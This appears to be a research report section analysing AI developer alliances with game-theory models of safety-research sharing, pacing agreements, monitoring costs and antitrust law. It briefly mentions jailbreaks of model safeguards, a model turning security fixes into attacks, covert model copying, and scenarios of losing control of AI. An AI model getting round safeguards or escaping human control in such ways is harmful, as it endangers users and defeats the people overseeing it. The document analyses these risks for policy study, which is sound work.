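The leading American developers were close together in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while its Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 55. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model also outranked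 Meta's new Muse Wonder. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to its position.

Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, so anyone could download the model. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago a closed model first did as well as an open one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares tests that have public questions with tests that have private ones.

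| Source | What it compares | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in October 2026 | 6–7 months |
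| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The true gap could also be wider because developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes.

None of these figures measures *θ*, which depends on what an advance costs. A developer that is three months behind on a much smaller budget might be at least as productive as the leader. It might also have kept up by learning from the leader's models, in which case it would contribute less to a partnership.

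If being behind reflects weaker research, the theory implies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would share capability research with one another before sharing it with followers. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon would then have to partner with each other. A leader has even less reason to partner with an open-weight developer, whose models it can download and study without giving anything in return. A follower would have a better chance of partnering with a leader if it could pay, or if it excelled at something the leaders did poorly. The gaps vary by skill, so a developer that is behind overall may still have something to offer.

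### Why safety research may bring unequal partners together

A developer that is months behind the leaders can still do damage that affects them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

As an earlier section explained, such damage can hurt every developer, so a leader may benefit when a follower uses its safety research. Heydari and colleagues' model leaves this benefit out. In the four-firm example, the benefit would have to exceed $8 for the strong firm to keep a partner with a *θ* of 0.25. The followers with the weakest safeguards might then be the most valuable partners, although the leader would still do most of the work.

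Followers may also contribute more to safety research than their capability scores suggest. Teams with different methods are likely to find different flaws in a model, which is the kind of complementary skill Zirulia describes.

The leader's benefit from sharing safeguards depends on whether they last in the follower's model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and may be able to remove the protections its developer added. A leader might therefore gain more by sharing such safeguards with a follower that keeps its weights private. If the follower releases its weights, the leader would do better to share methods that are hard to undo, such as ways to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge.

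## Published safety research and AI developers outside the alliance

When an AI developer publishes a safety method, every competitor can use it, including those that do no safety research. Developers can also keep safety information within an alliance, or privately share research that improves their products as well as their safety. Each kind of research affects outsiders differently, so each leads to a different prediction about who will join the alliance.

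| What developers share | Example | Effect on outsiders | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety methods | A paper on training models to refuse dangerous requests | They gain almost as much as members | Members would welcome them, but they have little reason to join |
| Members-only safety information | A report of a new way around a model's safeguards | They miss the benefit, and attackers may turn to their models instead | They want to join, and members admit those they trust |
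| Private research that improves both safety and products | A way to make a model more truthful | They lose customers to members | They want to join, but members may refuse close rivals |

Developers have a commercial reason to keep research that also improves products secret, even if other companies' users would be safer with it.

One organization can handle both published and private information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee that the Forum publishes information on its website and also has a private channel for sharing information.

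### Why publication weakens the reason to join

If a developer can read an alliance's results without joining, membership does not improve its access to them. Joining may still lead members to do more research, but in the earlier example with six firms and a shared benefit, that effect could keep only three of them in the alliance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* includes seven issue briefs and technical reports from 2024, eight from 2025 and seven from the first seven months of 2026. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum and a partner, the AI Safety Fund, allocated more than $10 million to research. A developer outside the Forum can use whatever is published from this work without paying for any of it.

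However, a developer needs skilled staff to turn a paper into a working safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine developers, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI. The index relies mainly on public information, and xAI did not answer its survey, so the company may have more safety staff than the index found. A developer without such a team would gain little from published methods, or from joining an alliance that offered only more documents. Ready-made tools, or help from other members' engineers, would give it a better reason to join.

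A developer outside the alliance may also want a say in the industry's standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The rating combines four scores: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anyone may comment until December 21, 2026, but the Forum will consult its members when it reviews the comments. A developer might join to influence the method if it expects customers or regulators to use the ratings to judge how quickly it fixes a flaw.

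Joining could also improve a developer's reputation. The developers with the worst reputations have the most to gain from this, but admitting them could make membership less impressive. Existing members might therefore refuse them, even if the alliance publishes all its research.

### Do published methods pull rivals upward?

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer can make its rivals safer without any alliance. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that a developer publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. Publishing detailed risk analyses also helps the public oversee the industry.

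Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of a strategy that favors the executive's own company, and it includes no figures. Companies that become interested in a practice also may not adopt it.

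The spread of safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks, is a partial test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic had one in 2023, and by 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their own. That fits his argument, but the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing and updating frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral had published none.

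Companies have also imitated each other in weakening safety commitments. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

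Publishing a safety technique makes it easier for rivals to adopt, but a company that pauses development loses customers even if another company has explained the reasons for pausing well. Amodei's argument that a company can raise its rivals' standards is therefore more convincing for techniques than for restraint. He also accepts that commercial pressure can lower standards, and that a company raises rivals' standards more when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

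Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies should publish evidence about risk because the industry cannot develop safety standards if outsiders have to trust companies' private judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so outside auditors do not yet have clear claims to check.

### How much safety research developers publish

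Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178, about 12%, as research on safety or reliability. The companies' work focused increasingly on problems that arise before a model's release.

Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, all through 2025. An AI model classified each item as safety research or not based on its title. The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

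The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that Finke apparently counted only the company's main research page, while much of its safety work appears on a separate alignment blog. Another reader objected that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. If so, safety makes up a smaller share of the research on those models than it does of publications. This secrecy fits the prediction that developers keep commercially valuable methods to themselves.

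Neither study covers 2026, but the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers that year on "existential safety", meaning their preparation for extreme risks. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, and six developers failed. The grade combines published research with strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers, so it does not show whether any company published more or less than before.

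### What members of the Forum share privately

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share unpublished information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing that is limited to member firms and covers three categories: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or in developing biological weapons.

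The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to use shared information only for certain purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. These limits help to stop members from using a rival's safety reports for product research, so a company risks less by sharing them. The limits may not work perfectly, because a company that learns what a rival's model can do cannot easily ignore this when planning its own models.

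The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May the Forum reported that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Both accounts come from the organization that runs the channel, and neither says how many reports members exchanged or how many attacks the sharing prevented.

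A developer outside the Forum doesn't receive these reports, which gives it a reason to apply. Existing members could benefit too, since a newcomer would share reports of attacks on its own models. But the Forum's brief also warns that sharing depends on trust, and that members will hold back if they fear competitive harm, legal liability or penalties from regulators. Each new member is another company that could leak or misuse a report, so members of a larger alliance may each share less.

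In April 2026 the same channel gained a more commercial use. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, which is training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, adds that they planned to report such attempts publicly.

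The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copying is hard to detect because the kinds of requests used to copy a model can also have legitimate purposes. Each company sees only the requests sent to its own models, and a copier that one company blocks may turn to another. Members therefore gain when another developer whose models rivals copy joins the alliance. A developer that relies on copying loses from the arrangement and would like to see members' reports, but admitting it would defeat the alliance's purpose. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that the industry's own defenses are necessary but not sufficient, and argues for government action.

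### Tying a public benefit to a private one

Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, considered an environmental agreement that would benefit every country but that free-riding would undo. They showed that linking it to an agreement on research cooperation could hold it together, because a country that left would keep the cleaner environment but lose a private benefit, access to its partners' research.

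The six-firm example can show how large the private benefit must be. Suppose each member also has safety information worth *c* million dollars to each of its partners, and sharing it costs nothing. The *s*-th firm to join now gains

(*s* − 1)(3 − *s*)/2 + (*s* − 1)*c* = (*s* − 1)(3 + 2*c* − *s*)/2.

This is negative once *s* exceeds 3 + 2*c*, so the largest stable alliance has that many members, rounded down. If *c* is 1.5, all six firms join. (As before, a firm with nothing to gain or lose joins.) If members publish part of the information, outsiders get that part for free, and the alliance shrinks:

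| Share of the private information that members publish | Largest stable alliance | Total public safety research (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 36 |
| One-third | 5 | 26 |
| One-half | 4 | 18 |
| All | 3 | 12 |

With ten firms, *c* would have to be at least 3.5 to bring everyone in.

Linking cooperation to a private benefit can create a new problem if the benefit helps members compete, because they may then refuse applicants. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, show that this can leave one group that cooperates, another that wants to join but cannot, and a third that prefers to free-ride. An AI alliance that rewarded its members with product research could divide the industry in the same way.

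Members must also want to make the link. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines when countries would vote to link two negotiations instead of holding them separately. Developers that already benefit from a small private pool, for instance, might not want to open it to more rivals just to get more public safety research.

Outsiders must also believe that the alliance would deny them the private benefit. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, confirmed that countries have less reason to free-ride if they would lose access to foreign technology by doing so. But Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, found a weakness when they applied the idea to the United States, which had withdrawn from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions.

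In a model of the world economy, Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union offered to share research with the United States if it cut its emissions. Some of the benefits of research reached everyone, and a parameter set how much extra benefit went only to partners. When this parameter was 0.66 or higher, all four gained from the deal and none would leave it. But if the United States refused to cut emissions, the others would generally do better by sharing research with it anyway. Over the period to 2050, there was no value in this range at which all three preferred to withhold the research. The United States could therefore expect to get the research without cutting its emissions.

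### The cost of withholding safety knowledge

An AI alliance that threatened to withhold safety information would face the same difficulty. Suppose that giving an attack report to an outsider would cost each member $1 million in lost sales. Without the report, the outsider would be more likely to have an accident, which would add $3 million to each member's expected losses. Each member would be $2 million better off sharing the report. The outsider can expect to receive the report anyway, so the threat gives it no reason to join.

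If the members still withheld the report, much of the harm would fall on the outside developer's users and the public. The harm would be greatest when the developer cannot join, because the threat of withholding the report cannot change what it does.

The danger may take some months to appear. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) reports a lag of six or seven months in cyber capabilities, so members might have about half a year to develop a safeguard and share it before open-weight developers need it. They would have less time if a rival copied the model, because a copy can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

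The most useful private benefits are therefore those that members can withhold from outsiders without making anyone less safe, such as a vote on standards. Another example is access to other members' models for testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, although an outsider's own model may be less safe if members don't test it. Reports about model copying also have commercial value, but withholding them from a developer that needs them could help unsafe copies spread.

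An alliance can share urgent warnings with outsiders privately instead of publishing them, since attackers could use some of the details. The Frontier Model Forum plans a trial of sharing information privately with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. This could protect those companies' users, but it would give the companies less reason to join. The Forum could limit that effect by asking them to report attacks on their own models in return.

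## What keeps members in over time

A firm that leaves an alliance still competes with the remaining members, so its decision depends on what they do next. The stability test borrowed from cartels assumes that the others stay together. Far-sighted firms consider whether their departure would lead others to leave.

### Counting the departures that follow

In the earlier example of six firms and a shared benefit, a far-sighted member of an alliance of five would stay. Leaving would raise its profit from $13.5 million to $17.5 million while the other four stayed together, but each of those four could then gain by leaving the other three. Once one did, the alliance would shrink to three, and the firm that left first would earn only $11.5 million. With far-sighted members, alliances of three and five are both stable.

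The alliance of six is unstable even when firms are farsighted. If one firm leaves, the other five stay together for the reason just given, so the firm that left earns 25.5 instead of 18.

The same reasoning works for larger alliances. If *t* is a stable size, the next one is the smallest *s* above it for which

(*s* − 1)² ≥ 2*t*(*t* − 1).

Starting from three members, the stable alliance sizes with foresight are 5, 8, 12, 18, 26, 38, 55 and 79. In an industry of 100 firms, foresight raises the largest stable alliance from three members to 79, and in one of eight or twelve, it keeps every firm in the alliance.

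These numbers would change if membership cost even one dollar. The third member of an alliance neither gains nor loses by leaving, so any cost would make it leave. The stable sizes would then be two, four and six. All six firms would stay together because if one left, another would follow, and the first to leave would end up with 17.5 instead of 18.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements—The Role of Foresight*, found that far-sighted countries can sustain much larger agreements than earlier models predicted, though not always efficient ones. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, explain that foresight lies between models that assume the other members stay after one leaves, which predict small agreements, and models that assume the whole agreement collapses, which predict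 full cooperation.

Binding contracts do not eliminate free-riding, because a firm can commit to staying out before anyone signs. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) use the same payoffs as the six-firm example, but let several alliances form and do not let anyone leave after signing. All the firms cooperate in industries of two, three, five, eight and 13 firms, but not in industries of four or six. With six firms, the first to act commits to working alone because it knows that the other five will then cooperate.

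A fee for leaving has the same weakness. Grabisch and colleagues find that it can make a larger agreement stable, and in the six-firm example $7.5 million would be enough to keep everyone in. But a firm that expects the other five to cooperate without it has no reason to sign.

### Agreements built on earlier ones

In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) proves that once an agreement includes everyone, nobody ever ends it, regardless of how patient the members are. The proof assumes that ending a smaller agreement also ends every wider agreement built on it.

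The six-firm example shows why this rule matters. When five firms cooperate and one stays out, the industry earns $93 million. When all six cooperate, it earns $108 million. If they share the extra $15 million equally, the sixth firm gets $28 million and each of the others gets $16 million, so the sixth has no reason to leave. But any of the others could earn $25.5 million by leaving if the remaining five stayed together. Paying all six firms that much would take $153 million, which is more than the alliance earns. Under Heitzig's rule, one of the original five could not leave and have the rest stay together, because its exit would end both agreements.

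Whether everyone signs is a separate question. Heitzig proves that they eventually do if there are only three players, if they care little enough about the future, or if their disagreements over shares are small compared with the gain from cooperating. In other cases, smaller alliances might keep forming and breaking up, and it is not known whether this could go on forever. The model lets members pay each other any amount. Without such payments, a full agreement would still last once it formed, but much of the proof that it forms would fail.

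### Two firms and a shared danger

When a member leaves a research alliance, the others lose some research, but an AI developer that leaves an agreement to pace development and speeds up may put every developer at risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would hold back without a government forcing them to, as some AI executives proposed that year.

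Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

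exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *α* measures how much its own progress helps it and *β*, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. The firm's payoff is the sum of these profits over time, discounted at a rate *r* and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

Under the *racing* strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a time and then pause. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance at speed *g*. If they are level with each other but slightly above safety, they pause until safety reaches their level. If they are too far above it for waiting to be worthwhile, they race.

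The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would lower the payoff from racing as much as the actual, changing risk does. The middle column of the table uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Strategies that are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
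| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the probability of disaster is below this limit, racing is worth the risk. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full benefit of its own progress.

If *r* is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm for every unit of current profit, and racing together is worth about 0.34. Both firms prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. This threat is believable, unlike the threat to dissolve the six-firm alliance, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival.

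The threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress. In a second version of the model, a new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible only after a fixed delay. Pacing still fails below the lower limit, and above the upper limit it works whatever the delay. Between the two limits, it can fail if the delay is too long, because a cheater can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is profitable once the hidden lead would raise the cheater's profit by more than about 36%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

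A two-firm model cannot predict how large an alliance will be, whether a third firm would join, or whether two firms would go ahead without the third. In such a model, a firm that breaks the agreement has no remaining group to free-ride on.

### Restraint without retaliation

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest can be enough to sustain cooperation even when nobody can retaliate. In its model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI and both states suffer a catastrophe.

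Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a great deal. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. The formulas then imply that if the other state pauses, racing is better unless a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the other state races, that ratio must reach about 8.9 before pausing is better. Between these figures, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause.

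Unequal states may choose differently. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause once the ratio passes about 1.4, even if its rival races. The weaker state keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6, because its best chance to get ahead is while the leader pauses.

This argument is stronger for states than for companies. A state may count the deaths of its citizens, which could easily outweigh the value of winning, while a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only its own lost profits. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but most of their evidence comes from opinion polls, public statements and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't establish how governments would weigh a catastrophe against winning.

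### Paying for monitoring

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that may agree to pause frontier AI development. Each can refuse to join, and each must pay for monitoring if it joins. In Gan's illustrative example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if nobody stops it. If monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

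A 32% chance of being caught is enough to remove the gain from cheating. But detection has to come while the other country can still respond. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month and the other country has *w* months to respond, deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore works only if the response time is at least 6.9 months.

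The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later in the pause has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed.

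| Month of the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation is worth more and can last about 25 months.

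When rivals are closer together, the follower has less time to make up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. This matters for the leading AI developers, whose models score close together.

Gan also finds that greater danger can weaken an agreement. If a race is very likely to end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to do nothing, and the rival knows it. With the high risks of the AI scenario behind Gan's model, an agreement at the original monitoring cost works only between about months 6 and 10 of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, greater danger always favors restraint, because a cheater that pulls ahead creates as much risk as a race would. In Gan's model, a country that advances alone can face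 less risk than two that race, so danger may discourage retaliation more than it discourages cheating.

### Detection and what follows it

Fast detection matters partly because it limits a cheater's head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements that countries could verify with devices built into AI chips. If winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, cheating is worthwhile only with a better than 74% chance of winning. Immediate detection would keep that chance near 50%.

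If the chips only report violations, the agreement's collapse could still be dangerous, because every member would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Chips that block forbidden uses would prevent this, but a country that secretly found a way around the block could gain a larger lead over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

The models make quite different assumptions about detection and response:

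| Model | How others learn of a departure or cheating | How they respond | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted firms in the six-firm example | Immediately | They leave too if it pays | Share the benefit |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Immediately or after a fixed delay | They race if it pays | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Too late to respond | They cannot | None |
| Gan | By chance, more often with more monitoring | They restart if it pays | None |
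| Aarne and Petrie | After a delay that affects the cheater's chance of winning | They always abandon the agreement | None |

None of these models includes false alarms. If firms carried out Fudenberg and Koh's threat to race forever, a single mistaken accusation would end their restraint permanently. Real members would probably want time to investigate, which would also give a cheater more time.

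### One outsider that nobody can deter

The two-player models can still show how an outsider might affect a pacing agreement if we treat the alliance as the leader and the outsider as a rival that always races. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if the rival will also hold back, restraint can last once the effective hazard reaches 0.5. If the rival always races, the leader gains from slowing down only when the hazard is above 1, and even then only for a while.

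Fudenberg and Koh calculate that, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader slightly ahead of such a rival earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up and then races. Slowing down brings only a short period of safety, and the leader loses its advantage. Once the outsider has caught up, further restraint by the members would not reduce the danger, because the risk depends on the most capable model.

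The members have more time if the outsider is further behind. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But the leader can't pause any longer without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

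These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's program. If it cannot, the leader's 12-month pause only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 94%. Slowing down at the wrong time can even increase the risk. When only the leader follows a monthly limit on risk, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows most when its models are most capable and the follower can catch up.

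A single outsider therefore damages a pacing agreement much more than an alliance that shares safety research. In the six-firm example, five members still earn far more with one free-rider than they would if nobody cooperated. Members of a pacing agreement might restrain themselves only if the closest outsider joins, or they might try to slow that outsider's progress. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Publishing research that improves capabilities would shorten the catch-up time.

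## Competition law on admission and exclusion

In the models so far, firms are free to set their own admission rules. Competition law restricts that freedom in two ways that can conflict.

An alliance that includes a whole industry may end competition in research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of using a joint research program to delay equipment that reduces air pollution, and of agreeing not to install it ahead of one another. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Excluding a firm from an alliance can also be illegal if it denies the firm something it needs to compete.

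### Joint research under American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as *illegal per se*, without asking what effects the agreement had. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, under which, Lawfare explains, they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A plaintiff who wins a private lawsuit can normally collect three times the loss.

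The National Cooperative Research and Production Act relaxes antitrust rules for joint research. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must judge a research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they owe a successful plaintiff only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the partners must report later changes in membership.

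The Act does not cover exchanges of price or cost information that the project does not need. It also excludes limits on a member's other research, unless those limits protect the venture's secrets. A pacing agreement would therefore probably fall outside the Act. Members would also have trouble using the Act to defend a contract that forbids them to work with a particular rival.

Lower damages encourage firms to cooperate but also make it cheaper to exclude a rival. Suppose that, in the earlier market where five firms share knowledge and exclude the sixth, the sixth sues for the profit it would have earned as a member. The table, which ignores legal fees, shows how high the five firms' probability of losing the case must be before exclusion stops being worthwhile.

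| | Each partner lowers unit cost by $2 | Each partner lowers unit cost by $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gain of the five from exclusion | $126 | $284 |
| Loss of the sixth firm | $153 | $245 |
| Chance of losing that deters them, with triple damages | 27% | 39% |
| Chance of losing that deters them, with single damages | 82% | None is high enough |

In the last column, the five firms gain more from excluding the sixth than it loses, so they could pay single damages and still profit. Only a court order to admit the sixth firm would then change the outcome.

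### When members may refuse a rival

In the early 1940s the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that gathered news and supplied it only to members. Its board could admit a newspaper that competed with no member. An applicant that competed with a member and could not get that member's consent needed a majority vote of the membership, and had to pay 10% of all regular fees that members in its field had paid since 1900.

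The government sued, and in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act. Newspapers could buy news from other agencies, but the Court did not require proof of a complete monopoly. The Associated Press could still choose its members, as long as it disregarded how an applicant would compete with existing members. In Bloch's model, this consideration leads five firms to refuse the sixth.

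Forty years later the Court was more lenient towards a smaller group. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices, but only members received a share of its profits. In 1978 the cooperative expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific said it was expelled because it also sold wholesale, while Northwest said it was because Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

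In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court's ruling that a cooperative's expulsion of a member was illegal per se. It held that courts should judge such expulsions under the rule of reason unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. The member's lack of a hearing did not change the test. The Court reasoned that cooperatives need membership rules to work well and that enforcing them does not usually harm competition.

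A small research alliance can choose its partners fairly freely. An alliance that includes most of an industry has to be more careful about excluding firms, particularly if it controls something they cannot get elsewhere. If leading AI developers shared reports of attacks only among themselves, an excluded developer could argue that it needed those reports to offer a safe product. The members could defend requiring every applicant to be able to keep reports secure more easily than they could defend letting each member veto its competitors.

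### Safe harbors in the United States, Europe and China

Firms would rather check a rule in advance than defend themselves in court, and the Justice Department and the FTC gave them such a rule in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The agencies said they would not, except in extraordinary circumstances, challenge joint research for its effect on competition in research if at least three other independent teams had the means and incentive to do similar work.

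The agencies withdrew these guidelines on December 11, 2024. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, they said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC began asking for comments on a replacement, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that they later extended the deadline to May 21. The agencies were still working on it in July, when antitrust experts told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *The Prompt* (2026), that they wanted the safe harbors back. Experts were still asking for guidance in November.

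A European Union regulation that took effect in July 2023 provides a safe harbor for joint research by competitors if their combined market share is at most 25% when they sign the agreement. If all firms are the same size, an exempt alliance can include at most a quarter of them. A larger alliance can still be legal, but its members must show that it meets the general rules.

The regulation also requires that every member have full access to the final results, both for further research and for use in products, although the members may limit universities and research institutes to further research. This protects weaker members from stronger partners who might keep the best results for themselves. The requirement does not help outsiders, and it may make members more reluctant to admit a close rival, since they cannot withhold any results from it.

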